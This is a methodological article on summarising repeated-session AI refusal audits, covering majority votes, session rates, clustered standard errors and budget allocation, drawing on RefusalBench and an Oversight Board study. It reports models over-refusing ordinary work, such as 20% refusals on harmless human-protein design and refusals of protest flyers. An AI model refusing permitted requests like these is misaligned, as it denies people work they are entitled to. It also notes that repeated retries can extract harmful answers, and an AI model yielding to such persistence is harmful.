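RefusalBench takes the most common outcome twice, once across judges and once across sessions. Its 141 main prompts form 47 sets of three. Each set applies the same protein-design task to three targets: a human protein with no known security concern, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues ran every prompt on 19 models, in five sessions each at temperature 0.7. All the models got the same short standing instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant.

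In the first vote, three language models from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21 label each response, and the session gets the most common label. If all three differ, the session gets the most restrictive label. In the second vote, the most common label over the five sessions becomes the label for that prompt and model. The researchers also keep the fraction of refused sessions. They give no tie rule for the second vote, although ties can easily occur with five sessions and a five-label scale, as in the example above.

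The vote among judges and the vote across sessions deal with different kinds of disagreement. The judges all read the same text, so if they disagree, either at least one is wrong or the text is on the border between two labels. A vote can correct one judge's mistake. The sessions are different texts, so if a model refuses in three and helps in two, all five labels may be correct. Taking the mode then hides the fact that the model sometimes helped, which may or may not be what the auditor wants, as the next section discusses.

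The judges' majority vote also has to decide each session's label before the most common outcome is computed across sessions. Suppose two of three judges label each of the first three sessions a refusal, and all three label each of the last two compliance. Taking the majority within each session first gives three refusals in five sessions, so the most common outcome is refusal. Pooling all 15 labels instead gives nine for compliance and six for refusal, which reverses the result. Pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is, since the model produced only five responses.

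Weidener and colleagues found that all three judges disagreed on 257 of 12,684 responses, or 2.0%. In 256 of those cases, the final label was direct refusal, indirect refusal or non-responsive. They conclude that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal, not about whether the response was a refusal. But their tie rule, which picks the most restrictive of the judges' labels, would produce this result anyway. There are only two other labels, so any three different labels must include at least one of these refusal labels. For example, the rule would label a response non-responsive if the judges called it non-responsive, partially compliant and compliant. The headline rates can change only slightly as a result, because the rule applies to about 2% of responses.

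The researchers later added one of the 19 models, from NVIDIA, and used two other models to judge it so that no model judged another from the same company. With two judges, every disagreement is a tie, so the same tie rule would always select the stricter judge's verdict. By the time Weidener and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.8 to their online leaderboard, two of the three original judges were no longer available to them, and they warn readers to keep the change in mind when comparing models judged by different panels.

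Inspect also keeps the two kinds of vote separate. The epoch reducer combines sessions, while a function described in UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* combines several judges' labels for one response. For panels of model judges, the default used to be the mode, with ties going to the label from the judge listed first. Two auditors with identical labels could therefore get different results if they listed their judges in different orders. The default is now a strict majority, which avoids this dependence on list order, according to UK AISI's *Model Graded*.

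Most of the published RefusalBench figures are session rates. The 20.0% refusal rate for harmless human proteins, for example, is 845 refusals in 4,226 sessions, and the online leaderboard also counts sessions. The modal labels appear mainly in comparisons between models. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, six sessions changed, three in each direction, and no prompt changed its majority label. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 sessions changed to refusal and one changed the other way, while 23 prompts changed to refusal by majority and none changed back. The modal refusal rate therefore rose by 16.3 percentage points and the session refusal rate by 15.9. The two figures are close because the model was consistent across sessions of the same prompt. The 23 prompts account for 115 sessions, so on most of them Opus 4.7 probably refused nearly every time and Opus 4.6 hardly ever.

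### How often one session matches the majority

Most audits run each prompt once. Larsen tested how often a single session gives the same label as a longer run, using Llama 3.1 8B with a larger Llama model as the judge. He took the most common of the three labels over all 20 sessions of a prompt as the reference, then drew smaller samples from the same 20 and checked how often their most common label matched it. One session matched for 92.5% of prompts, three for 95.1%, five for 96.3% and ten for 97.8%.

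Larsen also repeated the test at each of the study's four temperatures, using the five sessions at that temperature as the reference. The table gives the share of prompts that matched.

| Temperature | One session drawn | Three sessions drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one session per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, five at 0.7 and 1.0, and ten if the audit pools several temperatures. The aim is more than 97% agreement with the result from the full set of sessions, and three sessions fall short of that at 0.7 and 1.0. However, the full set at those temperatures has only five sessions, so five always agree with it, and the test can't show that five are enough.

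The overlap between sample and reference inflates the other figures too. When the sample is a single session, the match rate is the average share of sessions that got their prompt's most common label, which is the same as Larsen's stability index. In the invented audit it is 79%. Suppose a prompt has two labels and *p* = 0.5, so neither label is more typical. A session drawn from a set of five will match the set's majority label 69% of the time, because it is one of the five sessions that determine the majority, while a new session would match it 50% of the time. Most of Larsen's prompts got the same label every time, so the inflation is probably small on average, but it is largest for the unstable prompts whose labels the extra sessions are supposed to settle.

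The gains from adding sessions also shrink, in line with the binomial table. Going from one session to three cuts mismatches from 7.5% of prompts to 4.9%, and ten sessions still leave 2.2%. The remaining mismatches are mostly on prompts where no label is clearly the most common. Because most prompts are easy, an auditor can learn little from an average over all of them about how many sessions a difficult prompt needs.

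Larsen calls the 20-session majority the ground truth and describes single sessions that differ from it as misclassified. The majority is better seen as a reference point. If a model refuses a prompt 45% of the time, a session in which it refuses is a correct record of what the model did, even though the majority label is "not refused". Larsen's pooled majority also combines sessions at four temperatures, a mixture no user gets. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the majority label will be wrong too. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with a stability index below 0.8 was 14.3% with the Llama judge and 10.4% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the same responses. The Llama judge labelled 1,580 responses from two of the models as refusals that Claude called partial answers, and running more sessions wouldn't have shown which judge was right.

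## The most common outcome, the average and the extremes compared

Even if every label is correct, the auditor still has to turn the five labels per prompt into an overall refusal rate. The auditor can use the most common outcome, the average, or an extreme, such as the share of prompts that the model refused in every session or in at least one. In the invented audit, these choices give refusal rates from 15% to 75%.

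### The case for the mode

The case for using the most common outcome rests on four claims: labels have no natural average, readers want one verdict per prompt, one odd session shouldn't decide that verdict, and paired tests between models need one yes or no per prompt.

Averaging a direct refusal and a partial answer requires giving each a number, and any choice of numbers is somewhat arbitrary. Reporting the most common label avoids this problem, but so does reporting the share of sessions with each label. On a scale as fine as the one in RefusalBench, that means five shares per prompt, which may be unwieldy. Once the auditor has decided which labels count as refusals, however, there are only two classes, and the average is the share of refusals.

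A better reason to use the modal outcome is that it gives one verdict per prompt. A developer who wants to fix over-refusals needs a list of prompts that the model usually declines, and the modal outcome provides one. But a prompt refused three times in five appears on that list just like one refused five times in five. An auditor can deal with this by requiring a larger majority. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and collected 25 outputs for each, five from each of five chains of reasoning. The researchers classed a prompt as consistently refusing or consistently complying only if at least 80% of its outputs scored clearly that way, and they discarded the rest. This made sense because they wanted unambiguous examples for studying how models represent refusal internally.

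Dropping prompts with no clear outcome would distort an audit's result. With an 80% rule, four prompts in the invented audit count as refused, seven count as answered, and the other nine are dropped. Reporting only the 36% refusal rate among the remaining 11 would hide that nearly half the prompts had no clear outcome. It would be better to keep "mixed" as a third verdict and report 20% refused, 35% answered and 45% mixed.

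The claim about odd sessions depends on what made the session odd. If each run is an attempt to find a prompt's true label, a vote removes some of the mistakes. *Rating Roulette* (2025), for example, found that the consensus of three runs of a model judge agreed with human judgements better than a single run did on average. A refusal by the model under test is different, because a user who got that response would have been refused. Some odd sessions come from a fault in the audit, such as a mislabelled response, but the auditor can find those by reading the response.

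The average also gives an odd session little weight. In the invented audit, changing one label moves the session refusal rate by one percentage point. It usually doesn't change the modal refusal rate, because one label can't change the most common outcome on a prompt where the model is consistent. On a prompt with a three-to-two split, however, it can move that rate by five points.

Weidener and colleagues compared versions of Claude Opus with McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the cases where two models got different verdicts. If the models were equally likely to refuse, the differences would go in each direction about equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. All 23 majority verdicts that changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 went towards refusal, and the chance of 23 fair tosses all landing the same way is about one in four million. The researchers ran the test on single sessions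 rather than on majority verdicts, pairing each session of one model with the same-numbered session of the other, although only the prompt connects the two.

Using one verdict per prompt avoids those arbitrary pairs, and the verdict can be a proportion instead of a yes or no. For each prompt, an auditor can subtract one model's share of refusals from the other's, then test whether the average difference is zero. One way is to swap the two models' results at random within each prompt, thousands of times, and count how often the swapped data give an average difference at least as large as the real one. This test would detect a rise in refusal probability from 0.55 to 0.95 on every prompt. McNemar's test on the most common outcomes would miss this change, because in long runs the most common outcome would be refusal both before and after it.

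The mode is therefore a reasonable way to describe how a model usually responds to a particular prompt, but none of the four claims supports using it to calculate an overall refusal rate.

### What the mode leaves out

If a model refuses each prompt 30% of the time, the binomial formula gives an expected modal refusal rate of 16.3% with five sessions per prompt. For a model that refuses each prompt 70% of the time, the expected rate is 83.7%. As the number of sessions increases, the two rates approach zero and 100%.

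The mode therefore exaggerates the difference between the two models. Their session rates differ by 40 percentage points, but their five-session modal rates differ by 67, and the gap approaches 100 as the number of sessions grows. An auditor who runs more sessions to improve the comparison could make it more misleading.

The mode also hides much of the variation in a model's behaviour. When Larsen ran Llama 3.1 8B 20 times on each harmful prompt, 17.7% of the prompts got the same label in 16 to 19 of the 20 sessions. Reporting only the mode would make those prompts look perfectly consistent. On the copyright requests, the most common label covered only 57% of sessions on average, so the mode would be wrong for the other 43%.

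In all four of Larsen's models, prompts with more full compliance also tended to have less stable labels, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. An auditor testing harmful prompts should therefore expect many of the harmful answers to come from prompts that the model refuses at other times. If the model refuses such a prompt more often than it answers, reporting only the most common outcome leaves those answers out of the results.

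Even rare harmful responses add up when a system handles many requests. Broadwater estimates the number of failures in a deployed system by multiplying the number of requests by the failure probability per request. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B gave a harmful response in about 5.4% of sessions and GPT-OSS 20B in about 1.3%. If users sent the test prompts in equal proportions, 100,000 requests to each model would produce roughly 5,400 harmful responses from Gemma and 1,300 from GPT-OSS. If the risk were the same for every prompt, an audit that recorded only the most common outcome of five sessions per prompt would report almost no harmful outcomes for either model.

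### When the mode and the average agree

The most common outcome and the average give nearly the same refusal rate when almost every prompt has a refusal probability close to 0 or 1. Liu (2026) makes this point in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* by comparing two populations with the same average. Liu writes about correct and incorrect answers, but the same mathematics applies to refusals.

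Suppose a model always refuses 30% of prompts and never refuses the other 70%. Every session of a prompt has the same result, so the session rate and the modal rate are both 30% however many sessions the auditor runs. If a second model refuses every prompt 30% of the time, its session rate is also 30%, but its modal rate falls as the auditor adds sessions. An auditor can't distinguish the two models with one session per prompt but can with two, because the two sessions never disagree for the first model and disagree 42% of the time for the second (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

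The expected gap between the modal and session rates is also never larger than the chance that two sessions of the same prompt disagree. If a prompt's probability of refusal, *p*, is below one half, taking the majority of an odd number of sessions lowers its expected refusal rate by at most *p*. Two sessions of that prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at least *p*. The same argument holds above one half, with refusals and non-refusals swapped.

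In a five-session audit, a prompt with three refusals counts as 1 in the modal rate and 0.6 in the session rate. The difference is 0.4, and no other number of refusals gives a larger one, so the gap between the two rates can't exceed 0.4 times the share of split prompts. Kanke found that 7.5% of prompts were split for GPT-5.5, so choosing one rate over the other can change that model's reported refusal rate by at most three percentage points.

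In the invented audit, 60% of prompts are split, so the session rate and the modal rate could differ by up to 24 points, but they differ by only five. Taking the mode raises six prompts from three refusals to five and one from four to five. It also lowers three prompts from two refusals to zero and two from one to zero, so most of the changes cancel out. An auditor can't count on this cancellation. The politics category has three prompts with three refusals each and none with one or two, so nothing cancels, and its session rate is 45% while its modal rate is 75%.

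### Four summaries and the questions they answer

The table gives four summaries of the invented audit. The last column uses all five sessions. The other two columns show the average result with one or three sessions per prompt, taken over every possible choice of sessions from the five.

| Summary | 1 session | 3 sessions | 5 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused in every session | 45% | 20% | 15% |
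| Session refusal rate | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Modal refusal rate | 45% | 45.5% | 50% |
| Prompts refused at least once | 45% | 69.5% | 75% |

Only the session refusal rate stays the same in all three columns. Any of the other figures is incomplete without the number of sessions.

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), which tests whether models can match an ambiguous name to the right entity, uses the same method of choosing subsets. It reports Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* responses is correct, and Maj@k, the chance that a majority vote over *k* responses gives the correct answer, with ties broken at random. For a prompt with *x* refusals in *n* sessions, the chance of at least one refusal in *k* of them is

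1 − C(*n* − *x*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

An auditor who ran 20 sessions per prompt can use this formula to calculate what five sessions would have shown, then compare that result with a five-session audit.

The modal outcome is what the model usually does with a prompt, and the modal refusal rate helps someone plan how many requests to rewrite.

The session refusal rate measures how likely a user is to get a refusal in one attempt. The mode would measure this only for an unusual product that ran every request five times and returned the majority outcome. Some systems use this kind of voting for questions with a correct answer, where it can improve accuracy, but a chatbot user normally gets the result of a single session.

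Weidener and colleagues note that one refusal stops the whole run in an automated protein-design pipeline. If each call has a 10% chance of refusal, a run of 20 independent calls has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one refusal. Yet the most common outcome for each call over repeated sessions would almost certainly be compliance, so an audit based on most common outcomes would report a refusal rate near zero. Retrying each refused call once in a fresh session would cut the chance of failure per call to 1% and the share of stopped runs to 18%.

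An average refusal rate of 10% isn't enough to predict how many pipelines will stop. Suppose the model always refuses one type of request in ten and never refuses the others. If each pipeline sends a single type of request 20 times, only 10% of the pipelines stop, and retrying doesn't help them. The operator also needs to know whether refusals are spread across all prompts or concentrated on a few.

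Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, refusal is its most common outcome, but it has a 65% chance of answering at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The relevant summary for harmful prompts is therefore the share that the model refused every time. In the invented audit, that share is 15%, so the model answered the other 85% of the prompts at least once.

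Both extremes depend heavily on the number of sessions. Broadwater reports that, for all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with 100 runs per prompt than with three. Some fall is inevitable, because a prompt with a 2% failure probability has a 94% chance of getting through three runs without a failure but a 13% chance of getting through 100. The extremes are also sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of compliant responses as refusals, about 5% of the prompts the model never refuses will appear to have at least one refusal in five sessions.

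### How the Oversight Board kept every session

The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study in July 2026 that kept all the sessions instead of reducing them to one verdict per prompt. It tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The researchers chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the government (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each jurisdiction they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole.

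Seven templates asked for a protest flyer, a satirical poem, three kinds of yes-or-no opinion, and two kinds of material about violence. In March 2026, the researchers ran each prompt five times on ten models at temperature 1.0, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

For flyers and poems, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board found no significant difference for opinions, which the models refused 41% of the time in both groups, or for violent material, which they refused 94% and 92% of the time.

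To test these differences, the researchers used a generalised linear mixed model. This is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows each AI model, jurisdiction and target to have its own underlying tendency towards refusal. According to the Oversight Board's appendix, the odds of refusing a flyer or poem were 8.63 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.10. (The odds are the probability of refusal divided by the probability of no refusal.)

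The raw percentages give an odds ratio of only about 3.2. The regression estimates the effect for a given AI model and target, while the raw rates pool ten models that behave very differently, which usually brings an odds ratio closer to 1. Two of the models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, never refused a flyer or poem. The interval is wide at least partly because there were only five jurisdictions of each kind, and repeating the prompts more often wouldn't have added any jurisdictions.

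The Board also gives individual counts for some prompts, which show what using the mode would have changed. The table lists refusals out of five when the researchers asked two models for a protest flyer about the named leader of each restrictive jurisdiction.

| Leader | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 4 | 1 |
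| Xi Jinping, China | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 4 | 5 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | 5 | 5 |
| Session refusal rate | 64% | 64% |
| Modal refusal rate | 80% | 60% |
| Leaders refused every time | 20% | 60% |

Gemini and Llama each refused 16 of 25 requests. Gemini looks more restrictive when judged by the most common outcome for each leader, but Llama does when judged by the share of leaders it refused every time. A user who wanted a flyer about Xi could have got one from Gemini by trying again, while Llama refused all five requests for one.

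Using the mode would also have widened the contrast between jurisdictions for the model that the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4. The Board gives this model's flyer counts for nine of the ten named leaders. The model refused 19 of 20 requests (95%) about the four leaders in restrictive jurisdictions and seven of 25 (28%) about the five in permissive ones. Taking the most common outcome for each leader would change these rates to 100% and 20%. Four of the seven refusals in the permissive group were for Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, so requests about him would count as refused, while the three refusals for the leaders of Chile and Japan would not count. These samples are small, and the Board's main result doesn't depend on them.

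### Publishing the counts

Readers can work out all four summaries from a table of how many prompts had zero refusals, one refusal and so on up to *k*, so an auditor doesn't have to choose one for everyone. Here are the counts for the invented audit and for the Board's flyer requests about leaders of restrictive jurisdictions.

| Refusals out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
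| Invented audit (20 prompts) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (5 prompts) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (5 prompts) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the first row, the last three counts add up to ten, which gives the modal refusal rate of 50%. Multiplying each count by its number of refusals and adding the results gives 45 refusals in 100 sessions. The first and last counts give the two extremes. The row also shows how many prompts were close calls.

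Most audits should report the session refusal rate as the main figure, with the counts next to it. If the audit uses more than two labels, the auditor should also release the number of sessions with each label for every prompt, so that readers who define refusal differently can recalculate the table.

Publishing only the session rate and the rate of disagreement between sessions would save space but leave the modal rate uncertain. Liu works out the highest and lowest majority results possible given those two figures. In the invented audit, the session rate is 45%, and two sessions of the same prompt disagree 33% of the time. If these were the exact long-run values, the expected modal rate would be between 38% and 49% with three sessions, but could be anywhere from 12% to 78% with very many sessions.

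To see how the range can be so wide, suppose the model always refuses 12% of prompts, never refuses 22%, and refuses the other 66% almost exactly half the time. If the refusal probability for that last group is slightly above one half, the long-run modal rate is 78%. If it is slightly below, the rate is 12%. The session and disagreement rates are nearly the same in both cases. Five-session counts rule out many of the possibilities between these limits, but they can't distinguish prompts with a refusal probability of 0.49 from those at 0.51. An auditor who reports a modal refusal rate of 50% from five sessions should therefore call it a five-session rate, not the share of prompts that the model refuses more often than not.

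## What counts as the sample size when prompts are repeated

The invented audit has a session refusal rate of 45%, from 45 refusals in 100 sessions. To know how precise that figure is, the auditor needs its *standard error*, the typical size of the error that chance alone produces. For 100 independent yes-or-no results, the formula is the one pollsters use:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.050, or 5.0 percentage points

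That formula is wrong here because the audit has only 20 prompts. A pollster who asked 20 people the same question five times each wouldn't claim to have polled 100 people. Once a model has refused a prompt four times, a fifth refusal adds little information. If the auditor wants to generalize to requests of this kind, the right standard error is 7.8 points.

### Where the error comes from

The session refusal rate can be wrong for two reasons. The auditor may have picked prompts that the model refuses unusually often, and the sessions run on each prompt may, by chance, not reflect how often the model refuses that prompt. The variance of the rate, which is the standard error squared, is the sum of one part from each source.

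Suppose the auditor draws *n* prompts at random from a large population of similar requests and runs each in *k* independent sessions. Let *B* be the variance of the refusal probability *p* across prompts in that population. Let *W* be the average over those prompts of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single session's outcome for a given prompt.

1. For a prompt with refusal probability *p*, the share of refusals in *k* sessions has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*.
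2. Over randomly drawn prompts, the variance of that share is the variance of its mean plus the average of its variance, or *B* + *W*/*k*. (This is the law of total variance.)
3. The session refusal rate is the average of *n* independent shares, so its variance is that amount divided by *n*:

variance of the session refusal rate = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

The number of sessions per prompt appears only in the second term. Extra sessions on the same prompts do nothing to the first.

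Both *W* and *B* can be estimated from the invented data. For a prompt with *x* refusals in *k* sessions, the estimate of *p*(1 − *p*) is *x*(*k* − *x*)/(*k*(*k* − 1)). With five sessions, this is 0.2 for one or four refusals, 0.3 for two or three, and zero for none or five. The average over the 20 prompts is *W* = 0.165. The 20 observed shares have a variance of 0.122, but 0.033 of that (*W*/5) is noise that remains after averaging five sessions, so *B* is about 0.089.

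The variance of the rate is then 0.089/20 + 0.165/100, or 0.0061, and its square root, the standard error, is 7.8 percentage points. With unlimited sessions on the same 20 prompts, the second term would fall to zero, but the standard error would still be 6.7 points.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

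ρ = *B*/(*B* + *W*)

ρ is also the correlation between two sessions of the same prompt. It is 0 when every prompt has the same refusal probability, and the sessions are then independent observations. It is 1 when the model always refuses some prompts and never refuses the rest, and repeating a prompt then adds no information. In the invented audit, ρ is 0.089/0.254, or about 0.35.

Putting ρ into the variance formula gives

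variance = (*B* + *W*)/(*nk*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

The pollster's formula estimates the part before the brackets, because *B* + *W* equals the overall refusal rate times one minus that rate. The part in brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which repetition multiplies the variance. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.35 = 2.4, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.4, from 5.0 points to 7.8. Dividing 100 by 2.4 gives an effective sample size of about 42, which means the 100 sessions estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 42 different prompts run once each.

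Real audits can have much higher correlations. In Kanke's audit, only 7.5% of prompts were split for GPT-5.5, and about half were refused. From these figures, ρ is between 0.91 and 0.94, and the design effect for five sessions is about 4.7. Five sessions of a prompt therefore gave little more information than one, and the pollster's formula would give a standard error less than half the correct one.

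### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists long ago developed *clustered standard errors* to handle this problem in surveys that sample whole classrooms or villages. Miller (2024) applied the method to tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions and splits the variance as above. The clustered formula doesn't require separate estimates of *B* and *W*.

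When prompts are the clusters, the calculation subtracts the overall rate from each session's result (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) and adds up the differences for each prompt. A prompt with five refusals gives 5 × 0.55 = 2.75, and one with none gives −2.25. The variance is the sum of the squares of these totals, divided by the square of the number of sessions. For the invented audit, it is 57.75/10,000, which gives a standard error of 7.6 points. Multiplying the variance by 20/19, a usual correction when there are few clusters, raises the standard error to 7.8 points.

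When every prompt has the same number of sessions, the standard error can be calculated more simply by treating each prompt's share of refusals as a single observation. Dividing the standard deviation of the 20 shares (0.349) by √20 also gives 7.8 points. Miller recommends this method for repeated answers and warns against computing one standard error from all *nk* pooled answers.

The modal refusal rate has one value per prompt, so readers are unlikely to mistake its sample size for 100. But it is less precise, because taking the mode rounds each prompt's refusal share to 0 or 1. With ten modal refusals in 20 prompts, its standard error is about 11.5 percentage points.

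Another method is the *cluster bootstrap*. The auditor draws 20 prompts at random from the 20 in the audit, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a prompt is drawn, the auditor includes all five of its sessions. The auditor then computes the refusal rate, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. For the invented audit, the spread is about 7.6 points. Drawing the 100 sessions individually would give 5.0 again, so the bootstrap avoids understating the uncertainty only if the auditor draws whole prompts.

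*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a cluster bootstrap in a free Python library for comparing test results. It cites Miller for the claim that accounting for repeated answers can more than triple standard errors, but Miller's threefold example comes from different questions about the same passage of text. With *k* sessions per prompt, accounting for the repetition can multiply standard errors by at most √*k*, which is about 2.2 for five sessions.

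### These prompts, or requests of this kind

All of this assumes that the 20 prompts represent a larger population. If the auditor's claim is only about these 20 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no sampling error, so the *B*/*n* term drops out and the standard error is √(0.165/100), or 4.1 points. The pollster's figure of 5.0 points is therefore too large for a claim about these prompts, though it is still too small for a claim about requests of this kind.

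In an intermediate case, an auditor has a large bank of prompts and runs only some of them. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for a random sample of *M* items from a benchmark of *N*₀. The formula multiplies the between-item term by (1 − *M*/*N*₀), which is zero when the auditor runs every item. If the 20 invented prompts were a random sample from a bank of 100, the standard error for the whole bank would be 7.2 points.

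A developer can use the narrow version when running the same test set before and after an update to see whether the model has changed on it. Most published refusal rates, however, are read in the wider sense. A headline that a model refuses 45% of biology questions is of little interest if it holds only for the eight questions in the test.

The wider claim needs some caution even with the right standard error, because auditors rarely draw prompts at random. They write them or choose ones they expect to cause trouble. The *B*/*n* term then covers chance variation among prompts that the same auditor might have chosen in the same way, but not the difference between those prompts and what people actually ask.

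### Dividing a budget between prompts and sessions

The table uses the values of *B* and *W* from the invented audit to compare ways of spending a budget.

| Prompts | Sessions per prompt | Standard error, requests of this kind | Standard error, these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 2 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 7.8 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
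| 20 | unlimited | 6.7 | 0 |

Running 100 prompts once each supports a claim about requests of this kind better than running 20 prompts any number of times. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different kind of measurement. For a fixed total number of responses, the variance is lowest with one response per prompt, provided that new prompts are available and require no extra resources.

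New prompts usually do cost something, since someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs as much as *c* sessions, the variance for a given budget is lowest when the number of sessions per prompt is about

*k* = √(*c* × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If each new prompt uses as much of the budget as ten sessions, the optimal number of sessions per prompt is about four when ρ = 0.35 and one when ρ = 0.9. An auditor who wants the most common outcome for each prompt, or the table of counts recommended above, has to repeat the prompts anyway, but the repeats add little precision to the estimate of the overall rate.

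Miller shows how quickly the benefit of extra answers per question shrinks when prompts are scarce. In the example, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third, close to its value in the invented audit. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Setting the temperature to 0 to remove the session noise doesn't help. In Miller's example, which has two possible answers, every *p* becomes 0 or 1. *W* drops from 1/6 to zero, but *B* rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which triples the smallest variance that repetition could reach.

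*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to allocate a testing budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions until they ran out and then added new wordings. Repetition alone can't explain the upper end of that range, because asking each question three times can raise the standard error by at most √3, or about 1.7, compared with asking three times as many randomly drawn questions. The new wordings probably helped, and being able to run every available question may have helped too.

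Repeats are worth more when an auditor compares two models on the same prompts. Prompts that one model tends to refuse are often ones the other refuses too, so part of the between-prompt variance cancels in the difference, while the session noise doesn't. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, in which going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. (There is a slip in the arithmetic. With the correlation of 0.5 that the example assumes, the figures should be 12.9 and 6.8, which makes the case for repeats slightly stronger.)

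For a claim about a fixed set of prompts, it is more efficient to run more sessions on the prompts whose outcomes vary most. A prompt that the model always refuses needs few sessions, while one with a refusal probability *p* near 0.5 needs many. *Position* (2025) proposes *Neyman allocation*, a classical survey method that gives each prompt sessions in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Since *p* is unknown, the auditor first estimates it with a small pilot on every prompt.

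The weak point of this method is the pilot. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which noise from a small pilot made the method less efficient than equal allocation. With refusals, for example, a pilot of two sessions on a prompt with *p* = 0.2 gives two identical results 68% of the time. The prompt then looks perfectly stable and gets no more sessions.

Pooling the pilot with the later sessions also biases the rate. Prompts that happened to give the same result in every pilot session keep their recorded share of 0% or 100%, while additional sessions bring the others closer to their true rates. For prompts with *p* = 0.2, the average recorded share would be close to 10% instead of 20%. An auditor can avoid this by giving every prompt at least one session in the second round and estimating the rate from that round alone.

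### 75 refusals in 75 sessions

Weidener and colleagues set the passing mark at 95% for the 15 extra prompts that every model should refuse. With five sessions per prompt, seven of the 19 models refused all 75 times. The published 95% confidence interval for each of these seven runs from 95.1% to 100%, so its lower end is just above the passing mark.

That interval comes from applying the Wilson formula, explained in the next section, to 75 independent trials. Applying it to 15 prompts gives an interval that starts at 79.6%.

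For a claim about such prompts in general, the right answer lies somewhere between the two. It depends on ρ, which can't be estimated from these results because they don't vary at all. For the four Claude models among the seven, there is reason to think ρ is close to 1, because all their refusals on these prompts were blocks by a filter, and filters that check the prompt rarely give different results for the same prompt. Even a sample size of 15 may be too large, since the researchers generated the prompts from eight templates. If the template decided the outcome, the sample size would be eight and the interval would start at 67.6%.

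The 75 sessions are still a fair basis for a claim about these 15 prompts alone, and the published interval is valid for that claim.

The main results have the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 90.9% of about 700 sessions, with a published interval of 88.6% to 92.8% based on the number of sessions. But repeated sessions on the same prompt seem to have nearly always had the same outcome. Treating the 141 prompts as the sample would give a wider interval of 85.0% to 94.6%.

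### One odds ratio with two intervals

Weidener and colleagues also compared how often Anthropic's models and other companies' models refuse. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to 12,684 responses from 18 models, adjusting for the type of task and the level of biological risk. The odds of refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. This estimate applies to Anthropic's models as accessed through its service, including any filters.

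Clustering the responses by prompt gives a 95% interval of 14.58 to 30.34 for the odds ratio, while clustering them by model gives 5.70 to 77.55. The second interval is 3.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for odds ratios.

The comparison is between four Anthropic models and 14 others. Adding a thousand prompts would measure each model more precisely, but there would still be only 18 models. Clustering by prompt accounts for similarity between responses to the same prompt. However, it still counts Opus 4.7's responses to 141 different prompts as separate evidence about Anthropic, although they all share whatever is peculiar to Opus 4.7. A further regression estimated the variance on the log-odds scale at 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts. The researchers themselves consider it more honest to report the wider interval.

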